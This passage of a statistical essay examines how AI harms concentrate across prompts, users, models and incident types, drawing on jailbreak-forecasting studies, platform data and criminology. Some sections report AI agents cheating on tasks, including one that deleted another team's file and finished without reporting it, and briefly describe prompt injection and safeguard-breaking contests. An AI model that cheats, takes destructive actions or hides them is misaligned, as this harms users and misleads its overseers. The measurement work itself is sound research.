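The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. For the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the line is

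log(1/n) = aψ + b

where a and b come from the fit.

If we write the highest probability to expect among n prompts as 10⁻ˣ, the rule is that x is multiplied by the same factor, less than one, each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is one in a million (x = 6) among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 (x = 4) among 1,000, the factor is two thirds. The highest probability should then be about 0.2% (x = 2.7) among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% (x = 1.8) among 100,000.

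Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using several versions of Claude. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for up to 90,000 requests, and for some quantities went higher. They compared the method with what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error as a factor, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1.

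| Quantity forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among all requests | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a given probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 20 | 320 |

The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to predict 90,000. Since the average error was a factor of 50, some other forecasts must have been off by far more. In a safety test, it is better to overestimate the highest probability than to underestimate it, and the method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

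Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, calculated exactly from the model's token probabilities. That removes sampling noise but ignores every other way to word the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 or 500 answers per request and counting those that contained a key word. The average error in the highest probability was only a factor of about 1.5, though they excluded substances for which any of the first 100 requests had succeeded more than half the time.

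Chance affects the highest observed rate more than the average. If 10,000 requests each had a true probability of 1% and were sampled 100 times, the highest observed rate would be about 6% or 7%. If the requests with the highest rates were then sampled again, their new rates would be about 1%.

Forecasting the highest probability is also different from forecasting concentration. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single request is very risky. For example, 100,000 requests that each have a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer would produce about ten harmful answers, even though the risk is spread evenly across requests.

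### Another set of prompts, another result

Even a precisely measured Gini coefficient describes only the prompts in the test. If a set of harmful requests has a coefficient of 0.70 and a researcher adds an equal number of harmless prompts on which the model never fails, the coefficient rises to 0.85, although the model has not changed. Test sets also give every prompt the same weight, whereas in real use a prompt's contribution to harm depends on how often people send it.

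The riskiest prompts for one model may be harmless for another. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested 6,000 prompts on seven models. Of these, 509 produced a harmful response from at least one model, including 159 that did so from exactly one model and 18 that did so from all seven. At harmful response rates of around 2%, chance would almost never produce 18 prompts that drew harmful responses from all seven models, so some prompts are risky for every model. With only one response per model to each prompt, the results can't show whether the 159 harmful responses came from weaknesses specific to those models or from chance.

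Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to get past any refusals. They estimated the probability of harm for every version with a statistical method that needs fewer answers than brute force. Rewording often shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about one in eight million, compared with 28% for one rewording. Sampling 10,000 answers is easily enough to confirm the second figure but not the first.

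The riskiest wordings were checked for a subset of 100 requests by collecting 100 answers to each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the riskiest rewording. It rose from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The higher figures describe the worst of 25 versions, so a typical user's wording would be less risky.

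Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the highest risk among the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts. The test shows that one can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

A developer that wants to block the riskiest prompts should measure risk by request or topic, because users can word the same request in many ways. In the xenophobia example, the average probability over the 25 rewordings is at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. The original would rank near the bottom of a list of exact wordings, but the request would rank much higher if each request's risk were averaged over its wordings.

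## Users: do a few accounts cause most of the harm?

A developer cannot rerun a user's month, but the next month's data can help distinguish riskier accounts from unlucky ones, because riskier accounts should keep having more incidents than the rest. Two recent studies measured how harmful activity is divided among accounts, but each looked within a single period, so their figures need to be compared with the concentration expected from chance alone.

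### Paid requests for deepfakes

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studies Civitai, a platform where people share image-generating models and can offer payment for a particular image or model. Its dataset contains 4,847 of these paid requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025, including 323 for deepfakes, meaning images of real, identifiable people. Each Gini coefficient and top share below covers only people who made at least one request of the kind being measured. The last two rows are calculated from the published coefficients.

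| | Deepfakes | Safe for work | Adult content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 323 | about 2,500 | about 2,300 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Share of the top 20% of requesters | 56% | 53% | 49% |
| Lowest possible average per requester | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Average per requester if inclinations vary as in population B | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The categories overlap, since 299 of the 323 deepfake requests also count as safe for work.

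If all requesters were equally inclined to ask and made an average of two requests each, the positive-only Gini coefficient would be about 0.28, and the top 20% would make about 37% of the requests. Whatever the average, the coefficient could not exceed about 0.29, and the top 20% could not make more than 38% of the requests. All three categories are well above these limits, so chance alone does not explain the concentration. Either some requesters are more active than others, or requests come in bursts. People may cause bursts by reposting requests that nobody filled, as 14.4% of all requests had expired.

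Chance could still explain the ranking. The positive-only coefficient rises with the average number of requests per person, even if the inequality in people's inclinations stays the same. Suppose each category has its own pool of potential requesters, whose inclinations vary as risk does in population B. Averages of 2.9, 2.4 and 2.1 requests per requester would then produce the three published coefficients. Deepfake requesters would ask more often than the others, without their inclinations being more unequal.

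Testing this requires the number of requesters in each category, which Ghosh and colleagues do not report. The Gini coefficients give only an upper limit on that number. Everyone counted made at least one request, so inequality is greatest when one person made all the extra requests. A coefficient of G therefore requires an average of at least 1/(1 − G) requests per person, which means at most about 178 people can have made the 323 deepfake requests. If they averaged 2.9 requests each, there were only about 110 of them, and the coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The coefficients for deepfake and safe-for-work requests differ by 0.04, which is not much larger than that error.

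Ghosh and colleagues describe the differences between the categories as modest, but they also write of "a small group of users driving most deepfake-related activity". The top 20% of 178 users would be at most 36 people, with about 180 requests between them. That group is small, but it would be just as small if the requests were spread evenly across users.

The result is far more extreme if we include people who made no requests. Civitai had about 3 million registered users in November 2024, so no more than 0.006% of them made all the deepfake requests. If all registered users had been equally inclined to ask, 323 requests would have produced about 0.02 repeat pairs, but there were at least 145. This is overwhelming evidence that users differ in their interest in deepfakes, which few people would have doubted. A platform deciding whether to suspend the most active requesters needs to know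 how many of next year's requests would come from them.

### Toxic posts by AI agents

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts made over a year by about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network on which every account belongs to an AI agent. They counted a post as toxic if an automatic classifier scored it above 0.5, and 9,813 agents (31%) posted something toxic at least once. They grouped the agents by number of toxic posts, on a logarithmic scale, and found that most toxic posts came from moderately toxic agents. They conclude that toxicity is "rather dispersed", as earlier work had found for human users.

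That conclusion also requires knowing the size of the moderately toxic group. In an invented example, 7,800 agents have a few toxic posts each (19,500 in all), 2,000 agents have about 30 each (60,000), and 13 agents have about 200 each (2,600). The middle group accounts for 73% of the toxic posts but only 6% of all agents, so toxicity in this example is dispersed among the toxic agents but highly concentrated in the network as a whole.

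The paper's main text gives no chance baseline, but the published totals allow a rough one. If all agents had the same risk, about 12,000 toxic posts, or 0.17% of all posts, would result in 31% of agents having at least one. If the true total was higher, toxic posts were on fewer accounts than equal risk would produce, though this could also be because some agents posted more than others.

By the same calculation, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless post in 600 would label about 31% of the agents toxic even if none were, because the average agent wrote about 220 posts. Hashemi and Macy tested whether toxic agents follow one another, and to reduce such errors they repeated the test counting agents as toxic only if they had at least four toxic posts.

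If the harm is widely spread, changing all the agents makes more sense than removing some. Hashemi and Macy tested one such change by asking 500 agents that had posted toxic content whether they would share the same post again. Agents whose prompt included a step for considering possible harm were 43% less willing. The test measured stated willingness and did not track what the agents went on to post.

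### Counting the same accounts in the next period

One can estimate how much harm suspending the top-ranked accounts would prevent by ranking accounts on their incidents in one period and measuring the top accounts' share of incidents in the next. If all accounts carry the same risk, a high rank is due to chance, and the top 1% will have about 1% of the later incidents. If some accounts are always riskier, the top 1% will have more.

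The table applies this to populations A and B, with 100,000 users each. Everyone in A carries the same risk, while the riskiest 1% in B carry 24% of the total risk. Each row gives the average share of incidents from the 1% of users who ranked highest during a first period of the stated length.

| Length of first period | A, same period | A, later | B, same period | B, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
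| 1 period | 100% | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 periods | 15% | 1% | 33% | 17% |
| 100 periods | 4% | 1% | 25% | 22% |
| No limit | 1% | 1% | 24% | 24% |

After one period, the usual top share is 100% in both populations. The later shares differ by a factor of ten.

In B, the same-period share falls towards 24% and the later share rises towards it. In any population whose risks stay constant, the two shares approach the true top share in this way. The same-period share is too high on average because it is calculated from the accounts that happened to do worst in that period. The later share cannot be too high on average, because no group of 1% carries more risk than the riskiest 1%. A developer who reports both figures therefore gives a range for the true top share, apart from sampling error. The range is wide when incidents are rare, because the data are then too sparse to narrow it.

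If suspended users do not come back, the later share is also the fraction of later incidents that suspension would have prevented. The developer can use it this way without estimating the Lorenz curve of the underlying risk.

In sparse counts, the measure uses the same evidence as the ratio of repeat pairs. With M₁ incidents in the first period and M₂ in the second, the expected number of pairs with one incident in each period on the same account is

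(M₁M₂/N) × (1 + CV²)

Splitting a dataset into two equal halves leaves about half of all possible pairs of incidents, so the test loses some power, but it ignores repeats from a burst that begins and ends within one half. A gap of a week or two between the halves would also exclude most bursts that cross the boundary. The test still needs enough incidents. With 50 incidents in each half among 100,000 users, even population B would produce an average of only 0.27 pairs in which the same user had an incident in each half, and the later share would usually be zero.

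Unequal use changes the share of later incidents expected by chance from users who had an incident in the first period. In population E, where every message is equally risky, these users would have about 10% of the later incidents only because they send about 10% of the messages. A developer should therefore compare such users' share of later incidents with their share of later use.

### Hipp and Kim's test on 42 cities

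Criminologists have used this measure to compare cities. In *Measuring Crime Concentration across Cities of Varying Sizes*, Hipp and Kim (2016) used police records from 2005 to 2012 for 42 southern California cities with at least 40,000 inhabitants. They ranked each city's street segments by the previous year's crimes and calculated the share of the current year's crimes on the top 5%. The shares are averaged over cities and years.

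| Crime | Segments ranked by the same year | Segments ranked by the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 94.3% | 29.3% |
| Robbery | 94% to 99%, depending on the year | 39.3% |
| Car theft | 79.9% | 35.1% |
| Burglary | 71.8% | 34.9% |
| Larceny | 59.8% | 50.8% |

With the previous year's ranking, the figure for assault falls by more than two thirds to 29.3%, which is still almost six times the 5% we would expect if all segments were equally dangerous. Larceny becomes the most concentrated crime instead of the least.

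Some of that reversal probably comes from the number of crimes. Larceny is usually the most common of the five, so a year of data ranks the segments more reliably for larceny than for the others. In population B, the later share rises from 10% to 22% for the same reason, even though the risks stay the same. Hipp and Kim acknowledge that sparse data would lower their measure, and they checked how much it depends on the numbers of crimes and segments in a city. These numbers explained between 34% and 75% of the differences between cities in the ordinary top share, but only 4% to 12% of the differences in the later share for individual crimes. That check compares cities for one crime at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between larceny and assault comes from the number of crimes.

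The two measures differed greatly in Redondo Beach, a city of 66,000. In 2010 the top 5% of its segments had 100% of the assaults, which chance alone would also produce. When segments were ranked by the previous year's assaults, the top 5% had less than 18% of the assaults in every year, and less than 10% in several. In Escondido, a city of 140,000, this share stayed between 50% and 60%.

Hipp and Kim also ranked the segments by all years together, including the year whose crimes they were counting. The top 5% then had 66.8% of assaults. Much of the gap between that figure and 29.3% arises because chance highs and lows in a year's counts affect the ranking that is then applied to the same year. A developer who picks accounts using a full year of logs and then reports their share of December's incidents would make the same mistake.

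Ties can also bias the result. Chalfin and colleagues point out that when fewer than 5% of segments have had a crime, the software has to fill the top 5% with crime-free segments, and it may take them in file order. If the file runs from west to east, the added segments will come from the west. A list of accounts might run from oldest to newest, and old accounts may well differ in risk from new ones. Breaking ties at random avoids this bias, as does following only the accounts that had an incident.

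### Is it a measure of concentration?

Chalfin and colleagues object that Hipp and Kim's share mixes how concentrated crime is with whether it stays in the same places. They imagine a city with 1,000 street segments and ten homicides a year, each on a different segment. The share is 0% if next year's ten homicides happen on ten new segments and 100% if they happen on the same ten. They argue that the homicides are not concentrated in either case, because a random scatter would also put them on about ten segments.

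This is right about the counts for a single year but not about the underlying risk. If all segments were equally dangerous, the probability that all ten of next year's homicides would fall on last year's ten segments would be 1 in 10²⁰. Such a repeat would be overwhelming evidence that those segments carry nearly all the risk, and no single year could provide that evidence.

Another of their examples is harder to answer. When a large store moves, the thefts move with it. Theft is as concentrated as before, so the Lorenz curve would stay the same, but the later share would fall because last year's ranking now ranks the wrong street highest. A developer would have the same problem if an account changed hands, or if one user finished a harmful project and another began one.

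This mixture is an advantage when deciding whom to suspend. A few accounts may cause most of the harm each month, but if those accounts change every month, suspending last month's will not prevent it. Chalfin and colleagues accept that the measure suits judging whether identifying hot spots is useful in practice. They also suggest a variant that fits rare events better. It takes the segments that had a quarter of last year's crimes and measures how far below a quarter their share is this year.

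### How many complaints would removing the worst police officers prevent?

*How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated* (Chalfin and Kaplan, 2020) moves from measuring the later share to evaluating a decision. It examines the claim that a few "bad apples" cause most police misconduct, so that dismissing them would prevent most of it. The paper uses complaints against 11,283 Chicago officers from September 2012 to September 2017. Of those complaints, 2,566 concerned the use of force.

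The top 10% of officers had 70% of the force complaints, and 84% of officers had none. With 0.23 complaints per officer, much of this concentration is due to chance. If all officers had been equally likely to receive a complaint, the top 10% would have had about 55%. Chalfin and Kaplan report that the top 2% had 26.2% of complaints, compared with 18.3% when they assigned the complaints at random.

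They then followed officers hired between 2000 and 2007 who were still employed in 2017. They ranked these officers by complaints in their first 18 months, the standard probationary period, and simulated replacing the worst with officers from the middle of the ranking. In a second simulation, they ranked officers by complaints in their first five years. The table shows the estimated reduction in later force complaints.

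| Officers replaced | Ranked on 18 months | Ranked on five years |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Top 5% | 4.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 10% | 6.0% | 16.5% |

The published version of the study used slightly different data, with 2,885 force complaints. Its estimated reduction for the top 10% was 6.1%, according to a 2021 press release from the American Society of Criminology.

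The drop from 70% to 6% has several causes. One is that early complaints only weakly predict later ones. Officers near the top of the early ranking averaged 2.76 force complaints over the next ten years, compared with 1.67 for officers in the middle. If 2.76 is the average for the whole top 10%, the 6% reduction implies that this group had about 15% of the later complaints and that their replacements would have had about 9%.

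Luck in the early ranking only partly explains why the later share is only about 15%. A gamma distribution of risk with a shape of about 0.34 reproduces the 84% of officers without a force complaint and comes close to the 26.2% share held by the top 2%. If risks with this distribution had stayed constant, the top 10% after 18 months should have had more than a third of the later complaints. Officers change duties over their careers, and their risk probably changes too. The officers in the simulation may also have been more alike than the whole force, since all had joined within eight years. In either case, a risk curve estimated from one period would have greatly overstated the effect of dismissals.

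Early complaints help predict later ones. Of the 68 officers in the top 2% for force complaints during probation, five were also in the top 2% over the next ten years, when one or two would be expected by chance. Ranking officers on five years of records predicts better, but the department then keeps the riskiest officers for longer before acting. A developer has the same choice between acting early on little evidence and waiting for more evidence while more incidents happen.

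### Better predictions

A more elaborate prediction does somewhat better. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, trained a machine-learning model on Chicago officers' complaints, use of force, arrests, attendance and assignments. The 5% of officers with the highest predicted risk included about 22% of those who had a proven case of on-duty misconduct in the next two years. Officers in the top 1% were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to have such a case, but only 12.3% of them did.

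In Population B, similarly, about nine in ten of the users with an incident in one period would have none in the next. Whether suspending all of them is acceptable depends on how serious the incidents are and on what a wrongly suspended user loses. A warning or closer monitoring harms such users less than suspension does.

Stoddard and colleagues also checked whether predicted risk only reflected how active an officer was. Arrests, recovered guns and other common measures of activity accounted for less than half of the variation in predicted risk. The same check for an AI service would compare each account's predicted risk with the number of messages sent from it.

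Their most useful result for rare incidents is that complaints that were not upheld helped to predict those that were. Only 3.1% of on-duty complaints were upheld. A simple count of past complaints captured much of what the full model did. A developer could likewise rank accounts by frequent, less serious flags and then measure their share of the rare, serious incidents in the next period. If population B's minor incidents were a hundred times as common as its serious ones and the same users were at risk of both, the top 1% ranked this way would account for 22% of later serious incidents instead of 10%. If different users cause the two kinds of incident, the gain disappears, but the developer would see this in the later share.

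Detection quality also affects the ranking. From 2017, Chicago upheld a larger share of complaints, probably because investigations had improved. Stoddard and colleagues trained one model on data from before the change and another on data from after it. The rate of later misconduct was 22.1% among officers flagged only by the newer model and 6% among those flagged only by the older one. A developer that replaces its classifier between two periods should therefore run the new one on data from both periods before comparing them.

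### Banned users who open new accounts

A police department has to replace the officers it dismisses, and the replacements generate some complaints of their own. A service does not have to replace a suspended user, but the user may return with a new account. If the suspended accounts would have had a share s of later incidents, and returning users bring back a fraction r of that risk, suspension prevents

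s × (1 − r)

In population B, users with an incident in the first period have an s of 10%. If half of their risk returns after they are suspended, suspension prevents 5% of later incidents, and if all of it returns at once, suspension prevents none.

Banned users who open new accounts also distort the measurement. If a user has 30 harmful conversations, and is banned after each one and returns with a new account, the records show 30 accounts with one incident each, no repeat pairs, and a later share of zero for every banned account. By these figures the harm is spread as widely as possible, although one person caused all of it. Counting by account hides this concentration, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

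Banned accounts cannot have incidents, so a later share of zero for them is no evidence that the bans worked. The total number of incidents is more informative, but it is noisy. If the developer in population B bans everyone who had an incident and none of them return, the total falls from about 1,000 to 900. That fall is 2.3 times the standard deviation of the difference. If half of the risk returns, the expected fall is 50, and chance alone could easily produce or hide a change of that size.

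Linking accounts through payment details or devices can let the developer count people rather than accounts, but it may merge people who share a device. The developer should link harmless accounts by the same rule, because checking flagged users more closely inflates the number of repeats found.

To estimate s itself, the developer needs accounts that it could have suspended but did not. For minor violations, it could choose at random which accounts to suspend and which to warn. The warned accounts' incidents in the next period would then show roughly how many incidents the suspended accounts would have caused without a ban, though the warning may change behaviour. Comparing the warned accounts with the suspended ones, including any linked new accounts, would measure the effect of suspension over a warning. Neither comparison counts deterrence among other users. Chalfin and Kaplan also leave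 out this effect, and think it could be larger than the effect of the removals.

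## Models, developers and types of harm

Regulators and customers often want to compare a few models or companies instead of a million accounts. With so few units, each can have many incidents even if incidents are rare. The table shows how concentrated incidents look on average when they fall at random on ten equally risky models.

| Incidents | Mean per model (λ) | Gini | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
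| 20 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.145 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.109 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.102 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 0.04 | 0.101 |

Twenty incidents are still too few to rank ten models. Even if all ten are equally risky, the one with the most incidents usually has four or five, about twice the average, and a newspaper could easily call it the most dangerous. With 500 incidents spread over the same ten models, the Herfindahl index is within 2% of its value for perfect equality.

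Real differences are also much easier to detect among ten models than among 100,000 users. If five of the models have three times the incident rate of the other five, the dispersion test needs roughly 60 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting this. If half of the users had three times the rate of the other half, the test would need about 4,500 incidents. With hundreds of incidents and ten models, a high index almost certainly has a cause other than chance, but that cause need not be a difference in the models' risk.

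### Who gets into the incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public record of harms involving AI, compiled from submitted reports, many of them news stories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify its entries. Among incidents since 2015 that involve the ten most frequently reported developers, the tracker attributes 14% to OpenAI and 10% to Meta. The developer is unknown for almost half of reported incidents.

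These percentages fit together best if "unknown" is one of the ten entries. If it is not, the other eight developers would need an average of 9.5% each, which would put all of them almost level with Meta. If "unknown" is an entry and accounts for 48%, seven developers share the remaining 28%. The Herfindahl index for the known developers is then between about 1,500 and 2,100 points, depending on how the 28% is split among those seven. Treating "unknown" as a single company would raise the index to at least 2,700.

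The tracker now covers about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. If half have a known developer, chance adds only about 12 points to the index. The main problem is exposure because, as with users, if every use carried the same risk, the index for incidents would approach the index for use, which here is calculated from the developers' market shares.

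The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that incidents associated with OpenAI rose sharply in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The number of people using OpenAI's systems also rose enormously, so the count would have gone up even if the systems had become somewhat safer. Dividing incidents by use, as in the exposure baselines for users, would help account for this, but the database does not record use.

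Even that would not remove the effect of press attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents from the database, acknowledges criticism that reliance on media reporting limits what can be learned about failures. An incident enters the count only if someone notices it, reports it and knows which system was involved. A famous chatbot that displays its maker's name is easier to identify than the software behind an anonymous deepfake.

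In a hypothetical market, three developers have 60%, 30% and 10% of use, and their systems are equally risky. The Herfindahl index for use is 4,600 points. If the press is twice as likely to report an incident at the largest developer, that developer's share of recorded incidents rises from 60% to 75%, and the index for incidents rises from 4,600 to about 6,000.

The number of reports per incident gives some idea of how uneven press attention is. The 962 incidents had 4,743 reports, an average of about five each, but one entry on the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page has 46. It concerns allegations that ChatGPT helped to plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. The database's *Tesla* page has 29 reports on a driver's death in a crash with Autopilot switched on and 28 on the poor performance of the company's factory robots, so the number of reports evidently does not measure severity.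 Counting reports instead of incidents would also turn the Florida State case into 46 events and 1,035 repeat pairs, all for the same developer.

Chance becomes a problem again over short periods. The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). If half of these have a known developer and are spread at random across ten equally exposed companies, the Gini coefficient is about 0.19. A rise from one quarter to the next could easily be noise.

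### The same scenarios for every model

A test can give every model the same exposure. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the design. The scenarios come from 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one, the user asks the agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. These are some of the published rates:

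| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as one would expect from 140 independent runs. It is narrow enough to distinguish the model from Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not from models with similar rates. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% lies just above the interval, but that rate is uncertain too. If each rate is based on about 125 independent runs, the difference of 3.9 percentage points between the two models is only 1.3 times its standard error. Comparing them scenario by scenario might reduce the uncertainty, because some scenarios probably lead to more incidents than others for every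 model.

At the lower end, 0.8% would be one run out of 125. The actual number of runs is probably different, since 1.1% of 125 is not a whole number. Either way, the ranking of GPT-6.2 Astra above GPT-6.2 Sol is based on very few cheating runs.

The width of an interval also depends on whether it covers new runs of the same scenarios or new scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4.0%, and more runs would give almost exactly the same figure. But if the 25 scenarios are a sample of all the tasks a customer might set, the interval would run from 0% to about 12%. As with repeated sampling of prompts, extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty about new scenarios.

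The Gini coefficient of these rates is 0.59 for the nine models in the table and 0.47 without Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither figure would help a customer choose a model. The coefficient would still be 0.59 if all nine models cheated a tenth as often, and it would change if a company released three more versions of its worst model, even though the other models' rates stayed the same. Customers can compare the models directly by their rates and intervals.

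A model with a low rate in the tracker can still cause many incidents if it is widely used. If the test rates held in practice, GPT-6.2 Astra would produce more cheating in total than Gemini 3.8 Flash once people used Astra about 80 times as much as Flash. The database and the tracker could therefore rank developers in opposite orders, and both rankings could be correct.

The order also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A single index of harm by developer would need relative weights for cheating and vulnerability to prompt injection, which no concentration formula supplies.

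Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the competition that ended on 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Dividing by attempts corrects for the number of attacks on each model but not for the skill of the attackers. However, the contest keeps the models anonymous, so the best attackers can't target a particular company.

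### An average rank instead of a concentration

Two studies by overlapping teams apply Gini-type indices to types of harm, with the aim of setting priorities. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, rank political and physical harms as the most concentrated and conclude that they need urgent mitigation. The data are 816 annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, an open collection of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation names a type of harm and a group of people affected. These are some of the counts:

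| Type of harm | Annotations by group |
|---|---|
| Human rights and civil liberties | 40 vulnerable groups, 39 users |
| Autonomy | 29 users, 15 artists and content creators, 5 workers |
| Physical | 22 vulnerable groups, 14 users |
| Reputational | 19 vulnerable groups |
| Societal and cultural | 29 general public |

There are nine types and nine groups, so an average cell has about ten annotations. Several experts may also have annotated the same incident, in which case one event counts more than once.

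The index, called AIH, needs an order of severity. Vei and colleagues assign it to the groups, not to the incidents, so a worker's bruise and a worker's death have the same severity. Let m be the number of groups, ranked from least to most severe, and let fₖ be the share of a harm's annotations that concern group k. The curve runs through the points

(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ, k/m)

and AIH is the area under it. Group k adds a strip of width fₖ and average height (k − ½)/m. Adding up the strips gives

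AIH = (r̄ − ½)/m

where r̄ is the average rank of the affected groups. AIH is therefore an average rank on a different scale, and it does not measure concentration. With nine groups, it is 0.5 if all the harm falls on the fifth group and also 0.5 if the harm is spread evenly over all nine.

Vei and colleagues treat a strong correlation between AIH and the Criticality Index, an older cyber-risk measure also based on average rank, as validation of AIH. But they point out that each is a linear transformation of the other, so the correlation would be perfect for any data, including random numbers.

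The result then depends on how the groups are ordered. According to a footnote in the paper, the analysis uses alphabetical order. If this means the order of the groups, artists have the lowest severity and workers the highest only because of spelling. With that order and only the counts in the table above, AIH is 0.79 for physical harms and 0.54 for harms to autonomy. With the order reversed, the values are 0.21 and 0.46, so harms to autonomy have the higher value.

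Reversing the order always changes AIH to 1 − AIH, which reverses any ranking of harms. Vei and colleagues report that their ranking stayed stable under different severity orderings, but it cannot be stable under all of them. People may well agree that physical harms are urgent, but the index adds support for this only if they have first agreed on which groups' injuries matter most.

### How environmental harm came first

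The later study, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), uses 1,498 incidents exported from the MIT tracker in June 2026. The export sorts them into seven domains, the largest being malicious actors (567 incidents) and the smallest socioeconomic and environmental harms (24). The ordinary Gini coefficient across these domains is 0.44, whereas chance alone would produce about 0.03. But the boundaries between domains are conventional, and splitting the largest domain into three equal parts would lower the Herfindahl index from 0.24 to 0.14 even though the incidents stayed the same.

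In the data Giudici and colleagues use, each incident has a severity rating for ten types of harm, and each rating comes in three versions (direct, indirect and inferred), which they call pathways. For each type of harm and pathway, they count the incidents at each severity level from 1 to 5. The units of their index are these five levels, not people, models or incidents.

The index extends the average difference between two units to several dimensions. Let n be the number of levels, d the number of pathways, aᵢₛ the number of incidents at level i on pathway s, and āₛ the average number per level on that pathway. Then

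R = 1/(2dn²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ² )

Environmental harm has the highest value, 0.4612, followed by infrastructure at 0.4592 and property at 0.4500.

To interpret these figures, suppose that every incident has the same rating on all three pathways. With five levels, the occupied level has five times the average count and the other four have none. The distance between the occupied level and any empty one is √(3 × 5²) = 5√3, and the distance between two empty levels is 0. The double sum counts each of the four non-zero distances twice, so

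R = (8 × 5√3) / (2 × 3 × 25) = 4/(5√3) = 0.4619

In general the value is (1 − 1/n)/√d. The numerator is the ordinary Gini coefficient when one of n units has everything, here 0.8, and the three pathways divide it by √3. (The index can exceed 0.4619 only if the pathways pile up at different levels.)

The index for environmental harm is 0.4612, almost exactly the 0.4619 it would be if every incident were at the same level. If the incidents outside the main level all share one other level, there are only four or five of them per pathway. The index does not show which level has nearly all the incidents, because the formula ignores the order of the levels. It would also be 0.4619 if all 1,498 incidents had caused catastrophic environmental damage.

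Another set of AIH values in the paper settles the question. For these, Giudici and colleagues use the six ratings from 0 to 5 as the ranks. If every incident had a rating of 1, the second-lowest rank, AIH would be (2 − ½)/6 = 0.25. For environmental harm, it is 0.2499, 0.2499 and 0.2501 on the three pathways.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative defines a rating of 1 as "negligible", which in its current description of the scale includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. According to an earlier version of the tracker, only one incident had a direct environmental score above 1. Environmental harm therefore comes first because almost none of the incidents involved any.

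Giudici and colleagues treat a rating of 0 as no harm and ratings of 1 to 5 as positive severity, but 0 is rarely used. Their published values imply that about 1,493 of the 1,498 incidents are rated at least 1 for environmental harm, so nearly all the incidents without such harm are rated 1, the lowest "positive" level.

The same thing affects the whole ranking. The average direct ratings below follow from the published AIH values.

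| Type of harm | Multidimensional Gini (R) | Average direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.4612 | 1.00 |
| Infrastructure | 0.4592 | 1.01 |
| Property | 0.4500 | 1.06 |
| Physical | 0.4377 | 1.14 |
| Democracy | 0.4196 | 1.14 |
| Financial | 0.3909 | 1.34 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3870 | 1.33 |
| Privacy | 0.3784 | 1.37 |
| Civil rights | 0.3701 | 1.40 |
| Malicious content | 0.3592 | 1.65 |

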